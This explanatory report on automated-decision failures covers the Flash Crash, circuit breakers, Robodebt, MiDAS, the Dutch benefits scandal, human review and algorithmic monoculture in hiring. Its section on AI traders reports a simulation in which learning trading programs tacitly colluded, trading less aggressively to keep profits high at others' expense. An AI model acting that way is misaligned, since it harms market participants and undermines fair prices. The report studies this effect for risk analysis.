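The level A runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores, which measure how much authority the system has, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly people detect its faults. A system that needs a person's approval can therefore still score close to 1 if people detect its faults too late.

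In a hypothetical example from Srivastava and Sah, a bank uses a model to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The model makes a serious mistake on 3% of them, and each mistake that takes effect costs $50,000. If 85% of the mistakes take effect, the bank should expect to lose 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch most mistakes and only 15% take effect, the expected loss falls to $225,000. The bank would save $1,050,000 a month without improving the model, so reviewers who cost $100,000 a month would be well worth hiring. The example assumes that reviewers are good at spotting mistakes, which may be optimistic if people tend to accept a machine's recommendation.

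The split is useful because companies can measure some of what determines the middle term, such as how long a kill switch takes to work. It also shows that a more accurate model and a better way to stop it are separate investments. But the Knight calculation in the same paper is much weaker. Srivastava and Sah assume that Knight could have lost at most $500 million and that a fault had a 90% chance of causing harm. They divide the actual loss of $440 million by both numbers and conclude that each software release had about a 98% chance of a fault.

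One accident is not enough to estimate how often releases fail. If the maximum loss had been $1 billion, the same method would give a 49% chance of a fault for the same software. A firm whose releases nearly always failed this badly would also not have survived long enough to handle a tenth of the market.

They estimate that better oversight, including a kill switch that worked within five minutes, would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million. They assume that only 15% of faults would then cause harm and that the average loss would still be $500 million. But stopping a trading error early mostly makes the loss smaller. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-minute limit would have meant a loss of about $51 million. When losses build up over time, the level of automation affects both the chance of harm and its size, and the simple formula leaves out the effect on size.

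Nobody has yet measured how the chance of harm rises with automation. Srivastava and Sah suggest that a convincing study would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 with little automation, and records of how many similar systems ran without trouble. It would also need records of near misses, because faults caught in time rarely appear in public databases. They also acknowledge that automation may change the chance of a fault. A firm that trusts its automatic systems might test them less.

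### Thirteen minutes in May

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the Flash Crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices had been unusually volatile all day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. In the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton attributed this largely to worsening economic news from Europe.

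At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly this completed the order.

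At first, buyers of the contracts included high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very quickly and usually don't hold much for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold funds that follow the same index or shares in it. This spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market.

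The high-frequency traders soon began to sell as well. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The firms rapidly passed the same contracts to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. Meanwhile, buyers withdrew, and by 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen by more than 5% since 2:41.

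At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the mechanism looks for "stop" orders, which take effect when the price reaches a certain level. A falling price can set off one stop order, whose sale lowers the price and sets off the next. The exchange paused trading if such a chain was about to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

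The fall ended there. The exchange's owner, CME Group, reports that the market reopened at about 1,056.5 points and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

But many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after large price changes so that people could check what was happening, and these pauses removed many of the remaining buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny. By 3:08, E-mini prices were almost back to their level before the plunge.

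### An order that speeds itself up

The algorithm's rule was sensible in a normal market. A large seller who waits for busy periods usually has less effect on the price, because many people are buying. But the rule counted trades, and a sale adds to the count even when the buyer immediately resells the contract.

Suppose other traders buy and sell 10,000 contracts a minute. The algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's total, so it starts with 900. If each buyer keeps the contract, the next minute's total is 10,900 and the algorithm sells 981. But if high-frequency traders resell each contract five times within the minute, the 900 sales and 4,500 resales bring the total to 15,400, and the algorithm next sells 1,386.

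| Minute | Sales if buyers keep the contracts | Sales with 5 resales each | Sales with 11 resales each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |

If other traders resell each contract k times, each contract the algorithm sells adds 0.09 × (1 + k) contracts to its sales a minute later. When this number is below 1, the algorithm's selling rate levels off, at about 989 contracts a minute without resales and 1,957 with five. When it is above 1, which requires more than about ten resales, sales accelerate until the order runs out or trading stops. The algorithm's sales therefore hardly increase its own selling rate unless other traders resell the contracts.

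In reality, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute. It finished the whole order in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had sold a similar amount, partly by hand and with attention to price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The table overstates how much the algorithm's own sales sped up its selling, because frightened investors also increased the volume that day. But the rule would have responded to their trades in the same way, by selling faster as the market got worse.

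### Who caused the crash?

Chilton concluded from the regulators' findings that "there was no one culprit". Politicians and commentators were more inclined to blame high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested that explanation in the 2017 version of their study by examining every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using data that identified the accounts involved.

"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" divides the firms that trade in and out during the day into high-frequency traders and slower market makers, and measures how each group's holdings changed from second to second as prices changed. The high-frequency traders' pattern was the same in the crash as on the three days before, but the market makers' pattern changed. Neither group could have absorbed the order to sell 75,000 contracts, because together they never held more than 6,000, or 8% of that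 amount.

This is good evidence against the idea that high-frequency programs malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy. They may still have done harm, because ordinary behaviour can be damaging in an unusual market. On normal days, these firms tended to buy just before prices rose, taking the last contracts available at the old price before slower traders could react. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of others. The regulators based part of their account on an early draft of this study, so the two are not independent evidence.

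Researchers also disagree about how the algorithm executed the big order. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the algorithm only posted contracts for sale and waited for buyers, which puts less direct pressure on the price than selling at the prices buyers are already offering. But the published version of *The Flash Crash* reports that Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) found that about half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available. If they are right, the algorithm did push the price down, although this doesn't show how much of the fall it caused. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that their measure of the risk of trading with better-informed people was already abnormal hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was fragile before the big order arrived.

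Five years later, prosecutors alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, had also contributed to the crash. He had practised spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. One of his programs placed several large sell orders at once, a little above the current price, and moved them with the price so that nobody would fill them. Other traders saw a large supply and lowered their prices, so Sarao could buy cheaply.

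In his *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice (2016), Sarao admitted using this program about 14 times on the day of the crash. While it was active, its orders made up, on average, more than 20% of all offers to sell E-minis. The agreement does not say that he caused the crash. After he helped the government identify other cheats, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in jail.

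*The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, lists spoofing among the main causes, along with the big order. That seems to overstate the role of spoofing. Sarao used the same program about 3,650 times over several years, including on the two days before the crash, and the market did not collapse on those occasions. His false orders could still have worsened the crash on a day when real buyers were scarce. But an explanation based on spoofing would also need to show why prices fell so fast and why buyers withdrew, and the regulators' account explains both without spoofing.

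The Flash Crash is closer than Knight's failure to Perrow's and Leveson's idea of a system accident. Inspectors could have found Knight's defect by examining one server. In the Flash Crash, they could have examined the fund company's algorithm, the high-frequency programs and the firms' safety pauses separately and found that each worked as intended.

### Circuit breakers and their side effects

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. American stock exchanges had one for the whole market in 2010, but it required a 10% fall, and the Flash Crash stopped just short of that. Regulators have since lowered the limit. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

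In 2013 the exchanges introduced a separate system for individual shares. It blocks trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. This rule would have prevented the sales of large companies' shares for a penny that afternoon.

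These breakers respond to prices, so they would not necessarily catch an error like Knight's. A firm can lose a great deal on millions of trades at fairly normal prices. The SEC had addressed that risk in November 2010 with the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and stop trading beyond a set amount of capital. Knight was subject to the rule, but when it reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

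The five-second pause in 2010 is the most striking evidence that a halt can help, since prices reversed immediately. The pause gave buyers time to return and broke the chain of stop orders. But this is a single case, and a pause may work less well when prices are falling for a good reason. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought five seconds could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

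Circuit breakers have since had a mixed record. The whole-market breaker stopped American trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Markets reopened in an orderly way each time, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. On 24 August 2015, the breakers for individual securities halted trading almost 1,300 times. Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. When a fund or some of its shares stop trading, arbitrageurs can't easily compare their prices, so halting one security can make the price of another less reliable.

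A circuit breaker can also encourage the fall it is meant to stop. If investors expect trading to halt after a 7% fall, those who need to sell will hurry to do so at 6%. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this "magnet effect" arises in a mathematical model even when every trader behaves rationally. China seems to have experienced it in January 2016. Its new breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after 7%. The two limits were so close that investors rushed to sell between them, and the market closed early twice in four days. The authorities then suspended the breaker.

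### AI traders that act alike

The programs in the Flash Crash came from many firms with different strategies. If firms instead rely on the same few AI models, they may all sell at the same time. Suppose 100 funds each sell heavily on 5% of days. If they decide independently, about five sell on a typical day, and the chance that 20 or more sell on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all follow the same model, all 100 sell on one day in 20. A regulator who examines one fund alone would see the same level of risk in both cases. The same arithmetic applies outside finance, for example when employers share a hiring model.

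The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) that wide use of similar models or data could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a trading model that earns more when markets are in trouble could learn to act in ways that make trouble more likely. The committee did not measure how similar firms' models are.

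In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tested language models in a classic experiment in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. People sometimes ignore their own clue and follow the crowd, which can inflate a bubble. The language models relied more on their own clues than people did, but they could be led to follow the crowd when the instructions emphasised profit.

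This is encouraging about imitation, but traders who use the same model can act alike without imitating each other. Each trader in the experiment had a separate clue, whereas thousands of copies in a real market could read the same news report and draw the same mistaken conclusion.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading programs that learn by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative for everyone else. In markets with little random trading, each program learned that aggressive trading would provoke the others to retaliate. In markets with more random trading, aggressive strategies sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the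 programs abandoned them too soon. Because the programs all learned in the same way, they all made this mistake, and none traded aggressively enough to discover that doing so would have been profitable.

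## Benefit debts raised without human review: Robodebt

Knight Capital stopped its faulty router after 45 minutes because the firm itself was losing money. An automated system can run much longer when other people bear the losses. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former benefit recipients without a proper legal basis. To the officials running the scheme, false debts looked like part of the savings they had promised rather than errors.

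A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

### What the software replaced

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared with the totals their employers gave the tax office. A mismatch used to be only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to supply exact payment details.

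Under Robodebt, software compared the figures and the department told the recipient to explain any discrepancy online. If the recipient did not reply, agreed with the tax office's figure or gave an explanation the department did not accept, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the period of employment. It raised a debt wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received. The department could add a 10% penalty, deduct repayments from current benefits, take tax refunds or send debt collectors.

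This moved the burden of proof to recipients, who had to find payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department had said on its website that people needed to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. The department could have requested or compelled the records itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

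The scheme also treated a failure to reply as evidence. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be years out of date, and it deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Replying could also be risky, because some people confirmed a correct annual earnings figure without any warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the first online version.

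### A debt made by division

Suppose someone works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits. They correctly declare no income while on benefits. The employer correctly reports A$26,000 to the tax office but gives the whole financial year as the period of employment. The software divides the A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
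|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The person now appears to have hidden A$13,000. Suppose, as a simplified rule, that people can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a false debt of A$5,850, which the penalty raises to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

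The mistake was to assume that an annual total shows what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Both records were accurate, and the division was correct. Averaging would have given the right answer if the person had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, or if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to give the financial year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, notes that students were particularly exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

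The software had ordinary defects too. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. The department launched it nationally in September 2016 without testing the recipients' screens with users. Better testing could have caught these faults, but a program without them would still have averaged people's annual income across fortnights.

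### Nearly five years of warnings

Lawyers inside the government identified the problem before the scheme began.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary |
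| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said the law did not permit this use of averaging | The Department of Social Services never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for a debt that a recipient had challenged in the Federal Court | The Department of Human Services sought more advice and kept averaging |
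| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on such data alone on 19 November |

The practice therefore ended almost five years after the first legal advice and nearly three years after the scheme's failures became public.

### Why appeals did not correct the rule

Robodebt appeals mostly corrected individual decisions without showing the agency that the rule behind them was wrong. According to a minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, from 2016 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging. The Department of Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case and obtained other evidence of that person's income, but it continued to average income for everyone else.

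The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find them. The department could have appealed to a higher level, but the decisions there would have been public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the absence of appeals "shielded" the Department of Social Services from adverse publicity. The rulings also did not necessarily reach the right people inside the government. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews told the Commission she had never read a key tribunal decision from 2017.

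Suppose an agency raises 100,000 false debts, 1% of the recipients appeal, and all of them win. If the agency corrects only those cases, 99,000 false debts remain. The agency could also report that tribunals had overturned only 1% of these decisions, even though all of them were wrong, because so few people appealed. Robodebt's recipients found it particularly hard to appeal because the notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt.

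The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had the power to examine the rule itself and began to do so in early 2017. But the Department of Social Services first gave him a new internal opinion supporting averaging as a last resort, and produced the contrary advice from 2014 only when he pressed for it. Its officials then falsely claimed that the department running the scheme had since changed the process to address the earlier concerns. His April 2017 report criticised technical problems but accepted that the debts were accurate given the available information, and left out the question of legality. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which shows how a safeguard that relies on an agency's own account can end up protecting the agency.

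Two Federal Court cases finally forced a change. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The second, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in a settlement with a declaration that averaged tax data could not establish her debt.

### Refunds and settlements

In 2020, the government agreed to refund or cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment on a class action by recipients, Murphy (2021) declared such debts invalid where the government had no evidence of steady earnings or other support for its assumption, and approved a settlement of about A$112 million.

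Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to explain the scheme as a massive "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands more documents, which recipients used to allege that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to its illegality.

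*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) replaced the first settlement on 23 June 2026 with one worth up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Beach considered the case against the officials stronger from 2017 onwards, when the problems were already apparent. The parties settled, so no court has tried those allegations.

People who repaid money they did not owe can choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which may give them more. Services Australia expects the lawyers administering the scheme to make fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026). About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Recipients had to register,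 so the settlement, like the original letters, disadvantages people who do not answer a notice. One person objected that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they needed to register.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* estimates total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Most of this is the refund or cancellation of false debts, not compensation for the harm those debts caused.

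### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that began issuing fraud findings in October 2013. It sent questionnaires to people whose records did not match, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal appeal decided in 2019, alleged that MiDAS also spread a worker's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter. The penalty for fraud was up to four times the overpayment.

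*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Robert Charette, 2018) reports that the agency later reviewed the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone and found that 85% were wrong, or about 34,000 false accusations in less than two years. An earlier review of 22,427 cases had found an error rate of 93%. Like Robodebt, MiDAS made these errors without a learned model.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a self-learning model, which the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) explains that one of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The model sent high-scoring applications to an official rather than making findings of fraud itself, but the official received no explanation of the score. Tens of thousands of parents suffered in the wider scandal. Many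 had to repay a whole year's benefit or more because of a small mistake or a missing contribution. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model accounts for only part of the scandal, because many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies. The repayments were so severe because of an all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the highest Dutch administrative court upheld for years, until October 2019. A right of appeal was not enough protection in either country, since the Australian department ignored tribunal members who rejected its unlawful rule, and the Dutch court itself endorsed the harsh one.

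### An unlawful policy or an automated one?

There is strong evidence for seeing Robodebt as a failure of law and policy that a computer merely carried out. Officials chose income averaging, misdescribed the proposal to Cabinet and kept the scheme going despite legal advice. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to raise a debt when someone did not respond. If the government had obeyed the law, software could have compared the same records and passed discrepancies to officers without creating false debts.

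*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, warns that programmers may accidentally change a policy when they turn it into code. The officials who designed Robodebt had already departed from the law, so even code that followed their instructions exactly would have been unlawful.

The department could raise so many wrong debts because officers no longer had to investigate each case. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which officers would have needed about 43 years to review at the old rate of 20,000 a year. After the national launch, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. It could not have promised the same savings with those investigations, which would also have required officers to obtain the evidence that showed many debts to be false.

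Much of the apparent saving came from shifting unpaid work to recipients, who had to search for old payslips. Even so, the online system worked so badly that the department hired large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, and the scheme never came close to its promised savings. The policy had been attractive because automation was expected to be cheap.

The scale also weakened the evidence for each debt. The old process had concentrated on the most suspicious files, which had probably already yielded most of the money people owed. Robodebt pursued the remaining discrepancies from the same years, where a large overpayment was less likely. Extending a check from the strongest cases to nearly all of them can greatly increase the number of false accusations, even if the method stays the same.

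The unlawful rule was therefore the root cause, since removing it would have prevented the false debts with or without automation. Without automation, the rule might have affected some thousands of people a year. Automation extended it to hundreds of thousands and removed the officers who would have looked for better evidence.

### Does a human reviewer help?

In Michigan, 44% of the 22,589 fraud findings made with some human involvement were wrong, compared with 85% of those made by software alone. If the two groups of cases were similar, human involvement almost halved the error rate, but they may not have been, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Even 44% is far too high an error rate for accusing people of fraud.

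Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence, help to explain why reviewers miss errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

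*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) did not find this effect in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the recent Dutch benefits scandal had put them on their guard. Even if people do not defer to machines in particular, they may still defer too much to advice of any kind.

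Reviewers can do well when they have information the software lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child welfare hotline during a period when a technical fault caused some risk scores to be displayed incorrectly. The staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. They could draw on the call and other records, much as officials before Robodebt could draw on payslips. The Dutch officials who received a high score with no explanation were in a much weaker position to judge it.

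A requirement for human review can also be easy to meet with little actual review. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", but IAPP's *Privacy insights from Australian Royal Commission's Robodebt investigation* notes the criticism that a process with minimal human involvement may escape the restriction. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies can make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to use flawed software and someone else to blame when it fails.

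Requiring evidence for a debt matters more than requiring an officer's approval. Under Robodebt, an officer who only checked that the software had averaged income correctly would have approved nearly every false debt, while one who had to obtain payslips first would have stopped many of them. The old process worked roughly in this second way.

Even a good reviewer sees only one case at a time, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended measures to check the rule itself. It said agencies should publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and the government should consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. It also said the tribunal's successor should publish first-level decisions involving significant points of law, and officials should have a system for alerting senior staff to important rulings. With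 such a system in 2016, a single successful appeal could have prompted the department to re-examine every averaged debt. The government has accepted the Commission's recommendations, some of them only in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

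## One model behind many decisions: job screening and a robotaxi fleet

People who received Robodebt notices could not take their case to a different agency. A job applicant rejected by one employer can usually apply to another, which may accept them. Acceptance is much less likely if both employers use the same software.

Suppose ten employers each have a 0.2 probability of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they share a model that gives them all the same answer about her, the chance is one in five. As with the funds that share a trading model, checking one employer at a time would not reveal the difference. Researchers call this use of a shared model algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

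### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared model is not always worth the risk, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. In the paper's main model, two firms have one job each. They hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own reviewers, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

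In this example, three candidates would be worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the standard Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A firm's own reviewers put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its own reviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
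|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 61.8 each, although they would have got 62.1 if both had kept their own reviewers.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm and it ranks candidates wrongly, the second firm chooses from the same flawed ranking. If the second firm ranked candidates independently, it might notice a good one whom the first firm missed.

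Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both. Plackett-Luce, another common model, never meets the first, and monoculture has no effect under it.

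The losses in their numerical examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in another example the total falls by about 4%. In the example above, both firms choose the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is more accurate than that, both gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a "grave risk" to overall welfare there. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a more accurate tool improves hiring overall, but a weak reason to avoid shared tools. The effect on people whom a shared tool misjudges is a more serious concern.

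### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Employers that buy from different vendors avoid monoculture only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examined whether models that share components produce the same outcomes for the same people, and proposed measuring the proportion of people who get a bad result from every system.

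*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It compared three services for each of three tasks, using eleven datasets. The third column below shows the product of the three error rates, which is the chance that all three services would be wrong if their errors were independent.

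| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognising emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Judging the sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In all eleven datasets, shared failures were more common than they would be if the services failed independently. Improving one service did little to reduce them. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 of its errors on the WAIMAI dataset, but none was an error that both competitors had also made. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, errors shared by all three services made up 27% of those a service could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

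Independence is a strict standard, though, because every service may get a badly mumbled digit wrong even if the developers had nothing in common. Toups and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for a machine may be easy for a person. They easily labelled a random sample of the faces that all three services got wrong.

People also make the same mistakes as one another. Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with models that diagnose skin conditions and found that the dermatologists were more likely to all be right or all be wrong about the same image. But the models' results matched more often on images of darker skin, while the dermatologists' did not. Replacing people with models may therefore change who suffers from shared errors without making those errors more common.

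Language models have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would give 33%. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers to each question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. An employer that switches to another AI company's best model may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

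Some evidence suggests that correlated errors extend beyond language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI system that grades work, and found that the two made correlated errors. Shared assumptions from training could be the cause, but so could unclear grading conventions or disagreement among the human graders, and the data could not separate these explanations.

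Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. They had 20 language models rate real CVs against real job descriptions, and assumed that each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because the same quarter of applicants would get all the interviews. Applicants screened by many different models therefore have far fewer independent chances than the number of models suggests. The 20% is not an error rate, however, because some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable.

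### Can a shared model help applicants?

A shared model does not necessarily leave more people without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people miss out whichever algorithms the firms use. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because the next firm hires the runner-up. The calculation with ten employers implicitly assumes that each one accepts everyone above a fixed standard. Under that assumption, independent errors lead to more acceptances, which in a labour market would require more jobs.

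This objection is strong when the number of places is fixed. It is weaker for services such as speech recognition, where a system can understand one person without failing to understand another. Lending is probably somewhere in between. Even if the number of jobless people stays the same, a shared error can still determine who they are.

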